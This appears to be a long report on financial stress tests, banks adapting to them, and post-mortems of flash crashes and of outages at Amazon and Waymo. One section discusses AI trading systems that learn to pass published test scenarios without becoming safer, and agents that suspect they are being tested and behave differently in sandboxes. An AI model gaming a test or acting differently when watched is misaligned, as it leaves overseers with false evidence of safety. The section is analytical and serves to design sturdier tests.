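The Bank of England (2025) likewise presented the single scenario in its 2025 test as a way to assess resilience to a range of shocks. In the scenario, house prices fell by 28%, unemployment reached 8.5% and the Bank's interest rate rose to 8%, according to Mortgage Solutions' *UK banks able to support economy if house prices plummet* (2025). The banks' main capital ratio (their highest-quality capital relative to risk-weighted assets) fell from 14.5% to 11%. That still left them about £60 billion above their minimum requirements and systemic buffers, according to AJ Bell's *BoE eases capital requirements for UK banks after latest stress test*.

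Four months into the 2026 energy shock, the Bank of England found no sign that banks were restricting loans to protect their capital. This supports the Bank's approach. But it is weaker evidence than 2020 about whether the approach works for shocks whose cause the scenario didn't name, because the Bank's scenario had already included an energy shock, and the real one was milder.

All 32 banks passed the latest US test, in which they faced hypothetical losses of nearly $708 billion and their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8% to 11.2%, according to the Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). The fall in capital was the smallest since 2020, although the scenario was harsher than the previous year's in most respects, with a 58% drop in share prices. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* (2026) attributes the small fall to higher interest rates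 in the scenario rather than healthier loans. If that is right, the good result depended heavily on one assumption about rates. Passing is also weak evidence by itself, since banks passed the tests before 2008 too. The capital they would still have after the imagined losses is a stronger reason for confidence.

### When capital is in the wrong place

Capital protects a financial system when trouble comes from losses at well-capitalised firms. In March 2020 banks' capital held up well, but trouble also came from bond sales by hedge funds. The funds had borrowed heavily to bet on small price differences between US government bonds and related futures contracts, and when prices moved against them they sold bonds on a large scale. Breeden lists these sales among the causes of a short but extreme breakdown in one of the safest markets in the world, in which central banks had to intervene.

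The gilt crisis is an even clearer case, because the rise in yields made pension schemes more solvent. The value of the pensions they owed fell by more than the value of their assets, so a test of their solvency would have shown an improvement. Pinter and colleagues calculate that the investment funds' debts were at most 15–20% of the combined balance sheet of the funds and the schemes behind them. But the lenders had a claim only on the funds' assets, and the schemes could not get money to the funds in time. Life insurers held a similar mix of assets but kept the related debt on their own balance sheets, and they came under much less stress.

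Capital does not restore a service that has stopped working. A bank with plenty of it may still be unable to make payments after a cyberattack, and would then need a backup or a quick way to rebuild. In its July 2026 report, the Bank of England asked firms and authorities to reconsider whether their recovery plans were good enough now that advanced AI could find and exploit software flaws faster. Its examples of recovery measures included rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment and keeping a stand-in system that could provide a minimum level of service.

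The pace of selling may matter more to a market than the size of the loss. The Bank compared the gilts that hedge funds sold in 2026 with those that pension funds and insurers sold in 2022 before it intervened. The 2022 sales were about half as large, or 80% as large after allowing for the greater sensitivity of long-dated gilts to interest rates. But the 2022 sellers acted within a week, while the hedge funds spread their sales over a month and found willing buyers. Funds were also better prepared in 2026, which helped, although long-term rates rose less than in 2022. A scenario that listed only total sales would have made 2026 look more dangerous than 2022.

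## How tested firms and AI models adapt to the test

Banks that do badly in a stress test may have to cut dividends or raise capital, so they have good reason to study the test and prepare for the next one. Some of this preparation makes them safer, as regulators intend, but some improves only the result and may leave many banks fragile in the same way.

### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the way governments used statistical models to compare policies. Such a model describes the next state of the economy as

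yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where yₜ is the current state, xₜ is policy and εₜ is chance. The numbers in θ describe how people behave, and economists estimate them from past data. To compare policies, economists changed x and left θ alone. Lucas objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on the policy they expect. If λ stands for the policy rule, θ is really θ(λ), and a new rule changes people's behaviour as well as the policy.

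Lucas used inflation as an example. Suppose firms produce more whenever prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods. If inflation has averaged 2%, output will have been high in years when it reached 4%. A government might then aim for 4% every year, but firms would come to expect 4% and the extra output would disappear. A model fitted to the earlier data could have forecast well for as long as policy stayed the same, but Lucas stressed that such accuracy is no evidence about what a new policy would do.

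A published stress test is a policy of this kind. For example, a bank might have £8 billion of capital, £50 billion of mortgages and £50 billion of long-term bonds. The regulator publishes a scenario in which house prices crash, mortgages lose 10% of their value and bonds lose 2%. The bank would lose £6 billion. To do better in the next test, it sells £40 billion of mortgages and buys long-term bonds with the money, which cuts its loss in the scenario to £2.8 billion.

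The next test shows a much stronger bank, and the regulator's arithmetic is correct. But suppose interest rates rise instead, so that bonds lose 10% of their value and mortgages lose 2%. The old portfolio would have lost £6 billion, while the new one would lose £9.2 billion, more than the bank's capital.

Every bank that faces the same scenario has the same reason to make this switch. Ten banks that once held different assets could all end up with the same bonds without coordinating, and a rise in interest rates could then force them all to sell at once. A test that measures only first-round losses can therefore worsen the second-round losses that arise from interactions between banks.

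### How banks responded to the tests

Banks can prepare like this only if they can predict how the test will treat them. Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the US tests of 2012, 2013 and 2014 for the 18 banks that took all three. The correlation between projected losses, by bank and type of loan, was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013 and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. Much of this reflects size, since a bank with a lot of mortgages will have a large projected mortgage loss every year. The correlations for losses as a percentage of the loans were 0.58 and 0.74, or 0.84 and 0.90 without one extreme value.

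Their comparison of two stress scenarios is more revealing. The Federal Reserve published results for both in 2014, and each scenario set the path of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers. Yet a typical bank's losses rose by nearly the same proportion on every type of loan from the milder scenario to the harsher one, so preparing for one scenario largely prepared a bank for the other. Bank of America's losses, for example, were a little over 25% higher in all seven loan categories.

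Predictable results do not prove that banks adapted, because a bank that changed nothing would also get predictable results. Bräuning and Fillat (2020), in *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Bank Lending and Its Macroeconomic Consequences*, looked for changes in the loans themselves, using the records of individual business loans that the largest US banks must give their regulators. The portfolios of tested banks became over 5% more similar, on average, after 2011, while those of large untested banks hardly changed. Banks with poor results tended to have unusual portfolios before the test, and afterwards they made them more like those of banks that had done well. Each bank became safer on its own by spreading its lending more widely, but they all spread it in similar ways, so the industry as a whole became more concentrated.

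Share prices show a larger change. In *United They Fall*, Gandhi and Purnanandam (2021) measured how closely the returns of pairs of banks moved together after removing the movements of the whole stock market. The average correlation was between 0.01 and 0.10 from 1987 to 2008 and reached about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Stress tests probably explain only part of this rise, because the correlation rose just 0.08 to 0.10 more among tested banks than among untested ones. Other things also changed in those years, including monetary policy and the growth of exchange-traded funds. But just after a bank failed a test, its returns moved closer to those of other tested banks, and it is hard to see why these other changes would have an effect at that time.

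The same study has the most direct evidence that banks moved towards risks the test did not penalise. Gandhi and Purnanandam built a portfolio of traded assets whose returns were unrelated to the economic variables in the tests. After 2013, tested banks became more exposed to this portfolio than untested banks did.

Risk can also move to lenders outside the test. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Have Stress Tests Impacted Small-Business Lending?*, the banks most affected by the tests cut their small-business credit, but total credit to small businesses did not fall, presumably because other lenders lent more. Bräuning and Fillat found that firms in their data could not replace lost loans so easily. Investment growth fell by 14 percentage points more at a firm that borrowed only from banks with poor stress-test results than at a comparable firm that borrowed from none of them.

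### Changes for show

Some adaptation lasts only as long as the test. *An examination of bank behavior around Federal Reserve stress tests* (Cornett, Minnick and colleagues, 2020) found that tested US banks improved their capital ratios relative to other banks in the quarter when a test began, and that the improvement later reversed. *Gaming the test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj, 2025), a study for the European Central Bank (ECB), used confidential data to compare banks in the 2021 and 2023 EU tests with similar untested banks. Lower-ranked banks moved risky assets before the tests, according to Central Banking's *ECB study finds banks window-dressing before stress tests*.

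European banks can also report smaller losses by changing how they measure them, without selling any loans. In the EU-wide test, each bank applies its own models to a common scenario, and supervisors review the results. An ECB publication (2019) argues that this approach may be prone to gaming. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018) estimated how much each bank's projected losses would have changed between the 2014 and 2016 tests if its models had stayed the same. The banks whose losses would have risen most under the new scenario also had the largest reductions from changes to their models.

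Even a test with no pass mark can change behaviour. In 2022 the ECB ran a climate stress test that had no consequences for capital, and it did not publish individual banks' results. Gschossmann, Kok and De Cicco found in *Bank lending implications of climate stress tests* that participating banks still reduced their lending to industries with high greenhouse gas emissions, relative to other banks. The participating banks may have expected stricter rules later, or learned something about their own risks from the exercise.

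The tests still have some value despite this. *Test de la validité des stress tests européens* (2017) ran the loss models behind the European tests on actual economic outcomes and compared the predictions with banks' real losses. The predictions were good, and for the EU as a whole the study found no bias in the scenarios or in the estimated losses across banks of different sizes. It found some evidence that the tests understated exposures in countries whose banking systems were already weaker. The study provides good evidence that the tests can measure losses on loans, but little evidence about the risks they leave out, where adaptation should do the most harm.

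### Should regulators publish their models?

Banks would find it harder to tune their portfolios to a test if they did not know how the regulator computed losses. Daniel Tarullo, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, argued in 2016 that full disclosure "would permit firms to game the system". Leitner and Williams turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020).

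In their model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. It knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate. The regulator passes the bank if the estimate is above a pass mark. If the bank gains u from holding the risky asset and pays a cost c for failing, and p is its chance of passing, it will choose the risky asset when

p × u > (1 − p) × c.

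When u and c are equal, the bank needs a chance of passing above 50% before it buys an asset, and when c is four times u, it needs a chance above 80%. Better assets are more likely to pass, so a bank that fears failure avoids assets it knows to be bad. If the regulator reveals its estimate in advance, the chance of passing, p, becomes 0 or 1, and the bank buys anything that will pass, even if it knows the regulator has overestimated the asset's value.

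Secrecy also leads nervous banks to turn down some assets that would benefit society, but the regulator can correct this by lowering the pass mark. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the pass mark freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure. Partial disclosure can sometimes be better still. The result may reverse if the regulator must apply one pass mark to very different banks, which is closer to how regulators set minimum capital ratios in practice. In 2019 the Federal Reserve adopted a compromise and began to show how its models treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams's analysis suggests that banks might copy those portfolios and so become more alike.

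One argument for disclosing the regulator's model is that it may be wrong. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate ones could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large US banks, argues that the public should be able to see the modelling assumptions because the results depend so heavily on them. Its members would gain from easier tests, but its argument could still be right. However, publication does not guarantee useful scrutiny, since the test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was outdated even though it was fully public.

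Lucas's argument suggests another reason for regulators to be open about their tests. He thought outsiders could predict how people would respond to a policy only if those people understood its rules, and concluded that policy makers must take citizens "into their confidence". When a bank knows the test, the regulator can anticipate its response, even if that response is unwelcome.

In October 2025, the Federal Reserve proposed to publish its stress-test models in detail and to invite comments on the scenarios each year. In February 2026, it decided to leave banks' existing stress-test capital buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models.

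### When the participants are AI models

An AI trading system can adapt to a test even if no one at the firm is trying to game the test. If developers train the system in a simulator on the regulator's published scenarios and reward good results, it may learn to do well in those scenarios without becoming safer in others. Firms that train against the same simulator may also end up with similar systems, even if they started with different models.

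Suppose a regulator in the toy market of ten programs, with selling limits from 98 down to 89, announces that it will run a test in which the price falls to 95 and penalise every firm whose program sells. The four firms with limits of 95 or higher change them to 94.

| Initial shock | Final price with the original limits | Final price after the firms adapt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88 | 98 |
| 5 | 85 | 95 |
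| 6 | 84 | 84 |

The test has done some good, because shocks smaller than 6 no longer cause any sales. But five programs share a limit of 94, so a shock of 6 makes all five sell at once, which triggers the other five. The regulator's test would show a calm market for every shock below the size that causes a collapse.

Ordinary model updates can also make a test result out of date. If twenty firms each update their model once a month, on unrelated days, the first update will come about a day and a half after a joint test, on average. Most updates may barely affect how the market behaves, but the regulator would have to test again to know which ones affect it more.

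Recent models also often say they suspect they are being tested, a problem that the UK AI Security Institute discusses in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This suspicion could affect results from a sandbox, a closed environment where AI agents' actions have no outside effects. An agent that suspects a test might trade more cautiously because it expects to be watched, or more boldly because it thinks no real money is at stake. It might also behave as usual, so suspicion alone does not invalidate a result.

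If suspicion does change behaviour, a large number of runs without failures may be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 95% of 3,000 sandbox runs, but never in live trading. Only about 150 runs then show how it acts when it believes the market is real. If none of those runs contains a failure, the upper bound on its live failure rate is about 2%, compared with 0.1% if it had not suspected a test in any of the 3,000. If it suspects a test every time, the runs give no bound. The tester may not know which 150 runs to count, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. When many agents run on the same model, one unrealistic detail could make all of them suspicious at once and so make the simulated market behave unlike the real one.

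A tester can check for this by running a more realistic and a less realistic version of the same scenario and comparing how the agents trade. If they trade differently, the sandbox results are a poor guide to the live market. If they trade the same way, the results are more trustworthy, although both versions may still have looked artificial to the agents.

### Making the test harder to prepare for

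Glasserman and Tangirala suggest using more scenarios, varying them in kind as well as severity, and including feedback between institutions. In the earlier example of mortgages and bonds, a second scenario with rising interest rates would remove the reason to switch. The bank's loss in the worse of the two scenarios is smallest, at £6 billion, when it holds equal amounts of each asset. But this would encourage every bank to choose the same even split. Giving banks different scenarios would weaken that incentive, though nobody could then compare their results fairly.

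The regulator could instead prepare both scenarios and choose one at random after the banks have fixed their portfolios. A bank that had switched to bonds would then have an even chance of showing a £9.2 billion loss. This takes less work than running both, but a bank's capital requirement would depend partly on luck, and some banks might lend less to be safe. Both approaches require the regulator to have already thought of a rise in interest rates.

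Supervisors could limit these harms by separating the search for new dangers from the setting of capital requirements. Feldberg and Metrick, in *Stress Tests and Policy*, recommend that outside a crisis, supervisors use severe scenarios to learn about emerging risks and be wary of forcing rapid changes in individual banks' capital. Lower stakes should reduce the incentive to game the test, but the ECB's climate exercise suggests that banks would still react to it.

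Surprise timing works best against temporary changes meant to make a bank look safer. If banks learn the test date only after it has passed, they can't shed risky assets just for the few weeks around the test. They would need to keep good records all year, which costs money, but many large banks already report detailed data to regulators every quarter. A surprise test wouldn't stop banks from making a lasting move into risks that the scenario ignores.

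With AI systems, surprise timing also lets the regulator test the version a firm is actually using, before the firm can prepare a special one. Undisclosed scenarios help too, since developers cannot train on something they have never seen. But once a firm has run its system through a scenario, it can record what happened and use that in the next round of training, so the regulator would need a steady supply of new scenarios.

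## Whether flash crashes and other automated failures could have been foreseen

New scenarios help only if some of them resemble the failures that eventually happen, and post-mortems are one way to check whether they do. Exchanges record every trade, so investigators can reconstruct a market crash second by second, and large technology companies publish accounts of their breakdowns. These records often show what people knew beforehand, which test would have exposed the failure, and whether anyone had a reason to run it.

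### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC (2010).

Investors were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

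At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which officials identified to the press as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis to protect shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, which the group made partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time, had taken more than five hours.

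High-frequency traders, who use computers to trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions, probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Then, in 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, mostly with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staff called this a "hot-potato" effect. Waiting buy orders dropped to $58 million, and the price fell another 1.7%. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. The price then stopped falling and soon began to recover.

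A second crisis followed in individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after extreme price moves. Their staff then had to decide whether the data were wrong and whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and a significant number of firms withdrew altogether. In some shares, the only prices left were placeholders that dealers post when they must quote a price but do not want to trade, so some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their earlier price, but more than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges cancelled them.

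Each firm's decision to stop was sensible for that firm. The regulators' staff drew the general lesson that interaction between automated programs "can quickly erode liquidity" (the ability to trade without moving the price much), as quoted in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

### How the volume target sped up the selling

The sell program based its selling rate on trading volume, which fast traders raised by reselling contracts. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in total as traders resell it. In the next minute the program sells 9% of that volume, or 0.09m contracts, on top of what it would have sold anyway, so 0.09m corresponds to k in the earlier feedback formula. If nobody resells the contract, m is 1 and the feedback is negligible. If m is above about 11, the program sells faster every minute until it has finished.

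*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 2.4 million E-minis changed hands per day in the three days before the crash. At that rate, about 5,900 a minute, a program selling 9% of the volume would need about two hours and 20 minutes to sell 75,000. A tester who replayed those days' volumes would have seen a fairly gentle sale. Fixing the volume in advance removes the feedback, just as fixing the price does in the toy market.

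The real feedback was probably weaker than the formula suggests. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the price reached its low. The official figures imply that at least 450,000 contracts changed hands in that time, so the program made up less than 8% of the volume. News and other sellers also raised the volume.

### Rival accounts of the cause

Early explanations included a hedge fund's large options purchase, delays in price data and bursts of orders meant to slow competitors down. Waddell & Reed denied that its sale had been disruptive. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reports the firm's claim that its trades were about 1% of the day's volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily. This argument had some merit, since traders had run two single-day sell programs of at least this size in the previous 12 months without a comparable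 crash. But the day's total volume includes the frantic trading of the crash itself, so it is a poor measure of how many traders were willing to buy and keep the contracts.

Themis Trading, a brokerage, blamed the fast traders, arguing that their reselling made the program finish in 20 minutes. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2014 version of their study that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price just before the price moved.

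The timing of the sale gives some support to the view that the seller was not the only cause of the crash. The program sold more than half of its 75,000 contracts after the price had reached its low. It sold about 2,600 a minute while the price was falling and about 7,300 a minute during the recovery. If the amount it sold had determined the price, the price should have fallen faster in the second period, but it rose because buyers had returned.

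In 2015, five years after the crash, US authorities accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. But he had switched off his program about five minutes before the low, so his part in the steepest fall is doubtful. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton had already concluded that there was "no one culprit" (Chilton, 2010). If he was right, a tester could not have been expected to name the trigger in advance, since investigators with a record of every trade still disagreed about it.

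### What the data showed on 5 May

A tester could have learned how much the fast traders were willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues classified more than 15,000 trading accounts by their behaviour in the three days before the crash, and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied. Slower market makers, who also profit by buying and reselling, never held more than 1,500 as a group. The two groups' combined holdings stayed below 6,000, less than a tenth of the fund's order.

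During the 13-minute fall, net sellers among investors with longer horizons sold over 80,000 contracts, while net buyers among them bought only about 50,000. The gap of 30,000 contracts was five times the most that the two groups of middlemen had ever held. Other traders, including arbitrageurs, bought most of these contracts, but only at much lower prices.

Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the middlemen changed their behaviour in the crash. For each second, they compared the change in a group's holdings with the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. The relationship was the same in the crash as on the calm days for the fast traders, but it changed for the market makers. A simulation fitted to data from 3–5 May would therefore have had roughly the right rules for the fast traders and the wrong rules for the market makers. This is more encouraging for testers than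 the common view that everything changes in a crisis, though the evidence comes from one market and one afternoon.

Nobody was well placed to combine the information needed to foresee the crash. The fund knew the size of its order but not how much the middlemen would hold, and each fast trader knew only its own limits. The exchange could see every account and had created its five-second pause because it foresaw that automatic sell orders might set one another off, but it did not run the stock market. The SEC had come close to identifying the problem in January 2010, when its *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* asked whether fast trading firms with similar strategies might all make losses at once and cause large price swings.

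Smaller versions had also been occurring for years. *The Mechanics of a Mini Flash Crash* cites a count of more than 18,000 abrupt price jumps and falls in US shares between 2006 and 2011. However, the count dates from 2012, so a tester in 2009 would have had to think to look for these events.

### A model built after the crash

Within two years of the 2010 flash crash, a team at the University of Virginia had simulated the E-mini market with an agent-based model, in which many separate traders follow their own rules. They describe it in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500* (Paddrik, Hayes and colleagues, 2012) and *Agent Based Model of the E-Mini Future* (Hayes, Paddrik and colleagues, 2012). The simulated traders belong to six groups.

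| Group | Real traders represented | Typical time between orders | Most contracts one trader may hold | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small traders | 6,880 | 2 hours | 30 | 1% |
| Long-term buyers | 1,268 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% |
| Long-term sellers | 1,276 | 1 minute | no limit | 9% |
| Market makers | 176 | 20 seconds | 120 | 10% |
| Opportunistic traders | 5,808 | 2 minutes | 120 | 33% |
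| High-frequency traders | 16 | 0.35 seconds | 3,000 | 38% |

These are "zero-intelligence" traders. Each draws the size and price of its orders at random from a distribution that matches the real orders of its group. Fast traders also tend to buy when more buy orders than sell orders are waiting, and to sell in the opposite case, a pattern the researchers found in the CFTC's data. A simulated exchange sets the price by matching the orders. Because the traders have no other strategy, a crash in the model is easier to trace to how their orders interact.

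The simulated prices showed the same general pattern of returns and volatility as the real market. Paddrik and colleagues then used the model to test the leading explanation of the crash and concluded that their experiments confirmed it.

This is good evidence that the explanation could work, but weaker evidence that it is right, because a different mix of causes might produce the same fall. The simulation was also not a forecast, since the team took their six groups from studies of the crash and already knew which kind of event to look for. They also shrank the market to 1/32 of its size, which left room for only half a fast trader. They split each fast trader into about four slower ones, so about two simulated traders represented the 16 whose dealings with one another had mattered so much.

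The basic technique for building such a model was available in 2009. Hayes and colleagues describe Sergei Maslov's 2000 simulation, in which random orders produced somewhat realistic prices. But Maslov's traders were all of one kind and never cancelled orders. A better model needed records that identified each account, which the exchange and the CFTC had but most researchers did not.

Hayes and colleagues wrote that models like theirs do not give accurate values for quantities like volatility, but can show how outcomes shift as a rule changes. In their model, they tested a rule that would stop traders from cancelling an order for up to 1.25 seconds. Volatility fell, and trading did not become more expensive, although fast traders had warned that it would. The result assumes that traders would not change their behavior in response to the rule, which the researchers thought was probably untrue.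 Lucas made the same objection to economic models in 1976.

A later simulator works at the scale of milliseconds (Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues, 2022, *High-Frequency Financial Market Simulation and Flash Crash Scenarios Analysis*). According to *Recreating the Algorithm That Almost Broke Wall Street*, the crash would very likely not have happened without a sell program based on volume alone. HackerNoon's *How trading algorithms can trigger flash crashes* reports that raising one setting of a selling strategy deepened the simulated crash only until the setting reached 5%, which few people would have guessed. It advises large investors to simulate a strategy before choosing it. Such a simulation was probably the most practical test anyone could have run before 6 May, and the fund had a modest reason to run it, since a badly executed sale would cost it money.

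### Portfolio insurance in 1987

People had described the danger much more clearly before the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 22.6% in a day. Many pension funds were using portfolio insurance, a trading rule under which a fund sold stock-index futures as the market fell, so that it would lose little more if the fall continued.

The official inquiry, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), estimated that between $60 billion and $90 billion was managed under such rules. A typical rule required the sale of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Prices fell about 10% in the week before the crash, so the rules required at least $12 billion of sales, but the funds had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. They still had at least $8 billion to sell, which gave other traders an incentive to sell first.

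Anyone who knew the two inputs could have done this calculation months earlier. Bruce Jacobs, then at the insurer Prudential, warned in a 1983 memo that price movements would snowball if many investors used the strategy. In August 1987 the economist Sanford Grossman explained why buyers might be missing, in *An Analysis of the Implications for Stock and Futures Price Volatility of Program Trading and Dynamic Hedging Strategies*. When investors protect themselves by buying options, option prices show how many want protection. When they follow a private selling rule instead, nobody can see how much selling is planned, so potential buyers do not set money aside for it.

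Neither man predicted the date or the size of the fall. To estimate the size, a tester would have needed to know how much the automated sales would lower prices. At $75 billion, a 1% fall in prices would trigger about $1.5 billion of sales. If those sales lowered prices by another 0.3%, the feedback would fade quickly. If they lowered prices by 0.9%, the total fall would be ten times the original shock. Nobody had seen sales on this scale, so past data could not show which figure was closer.

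The role of portfolio insurance is also still disputed. Richard Roll (1988) pointed out in *The International Crash of October 1987* that share prices fell that month in all 23 countries he studied, and in most of them few investors used computerised trading. The warnings may have described a real mechanism that explains only part of the crash.

### Treasuries in 2014 and sterling in 2016

By 2014 regulators knew what a flash crash looked like, but two more caught them by surprise. On 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded within 12 minutes. Staff of five US agencies studied the transaction records, and their *Joint Staff Report* (2015) found no single cause. Weak US retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but the few other times since 1998 that yields had moved as much in a day, there had been major policy news.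 No large sell program was involved this time, and bond prices shot up before falling back.

On 7 October 2016, a few minutes after midnight in London, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar and soon regained much of the loss. *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), a report by a committee of central banks at the Bank for International Settlements, attributes the fall to a combination of circumstances. Few people trade sterling at that hour, and those working then had less experience with it. Banks that had sold currency options had to sell pounds as the price fell. A trading pause on the futures exchange, like the one that had helped in 2010, seems to have made matters worse by depriving other firms' systems of a price they relied on.

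A scenario copied from 2010, with one big seller and a volume target, would have missed both later events, but a broader one might have caught them. In all three cases, orders became scarce just as somebody needed to trade, and firms that normally step in held back or traded in smaller amounts. A tester could have asked what would happen in any fast electronic market if half of those firms stopped trading for five minutes. The answer would have been useful even if the tester didn't know why the firms might stop.

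### Amazon's address records

Outside finance, one company often owns all the interacting parts and has the means and motive to test them together. On 19–20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted apps and websites around the world for much of a day. Amazon explained the fault in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

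Many of Amazon's other services depend on its database DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through a record of its servers' internet addresses. One automated component writes plans for updating that record. Three copies of another component, called enactors, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

That night one enactor was unusually slow. It checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied the plan, a second enactor applied a much newer one, which made the check out of date. The slow enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second enactor's cleanup deleted old plans, including the one that was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the automation could not repair the record by itself.

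In a simplified version, the slow enactor takes two steps (check, apply) and the fast one takes three (check, apply, clean up). These steps can interleave in ten orders. The failure occurs in the two orders where the slow enactor checks before the fast one applies its plan, then applies its own plan just before the clean-up. Testing each enactor alone would never reveal the fault, and testing them together at normal speed would rarely do so. A program that lists every possible order would find it at once.

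Amazon has used such programs for years. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how engineers wrote a precise model of part of DynamoDB and used a program to explore its possible sequences of events. The program found a fault that could lose data and that took at least 35 steps to appear. In this case, the type of failure was textbook knowledge and the company already had a suitable method. The difficulty was deciding which of its many components were worth the effort of modelling.

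Engineers repaired the address record by hand in under three hours, but recovery took until the following afternoon because of a second interaction. A system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the outage. When it tried to reconnect to all of them at once, the work took so long that connections expired before it was done, and the system had to start again. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system. Amazon has since promised new tests of this recovery process. A large enough rehearsal of a DynamoDB outage would have exposed the failure, whatever had caused the outage.

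### Waymo's stalled cars

Two months later, on 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across about a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the company explained in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that they sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

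A hypothetical example shows how suddenly this can happen. If five employees each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer ten a minute. At eight requests a minute, a car seldom waits long. At 16 a minute, the backlog grows by six every minute, so after 20 minutes 120 cars are waiting and the next car will wait 12 minutes. A test with one car would not reveal this delay, because an employee would answer its request in 30 seconds.

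The blackout was a common cause, but the cars also affected one another through the queue. A predefined scenario would still have revealed the problem, as it would for an outage at a shared supplier, if the tester had put the whole fleet in the dark area and counted the requests. Waymo had good reason to run this test, and its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. The company said it had introduced the confirmations early on, out of caution, and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It had foreseen dark traffic lights, but apparently not so many cars facing them at the same time.

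### Foreseeing the type and foreseeing the trigger

Foreseeing a failure can mean foreseeing its type, that is, which participants react to what and why their reactions reinforce one another. It can also mean foreseeing the trigger, time or size, which is much harder and hardly ever happened in these cases.

| Failure | What people had described beforehand | What nobody is known to have predicted |
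|---|---|---|
| Shares, 1987 | Selling rules that reinforce a fall | The date and the size |
| E-mini, 2010 | Cascades of automatic orders; similar fast strategies failing together | A volume target sped up by reselling |
| US Treasuries, 2014 | Flash crashes in shares and futures | A surge in bond prices without major news |
| Sterling, 2016 | Flash crashes in several markets | The particular mix of circumstances |
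| Amazon, 2025 | Faults that depend on the order of events | This fault in this component |
| Waymo, 2025 | Dark traffic lights; overloaded queues | A blackout large enough to cause a long backlog |

For many remedies, it is enough to know the type of failure to expect. A sell program that stops when the price has fallen 2% protects the market whether the other sellers are worried about Greece or reacting to a spoofer. To set its buffers, however, a bank also needs to know roughly how large a loss to prepare for. Timing matters most to people monitoring a live market, and there are claims of success in anticipating it too. One measure of order flow was abnormal for hours before the 2010 crash, according to its inventors.

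A type of failure can also be described too vaguely to be useful. The warning that "automated traders might interact badly", for example, has applied to every trading day since the 1980s. Useful warnings include a quantity that someone can check, such as the $12 billion of sales in 1987, the 6,000 contracts that middlemen would hold in 2010, or the number of requests that Waymo's staff could answer. In 2010 and 2025 the figures existed, but nobody is known to have compared them with the load on a bad day.

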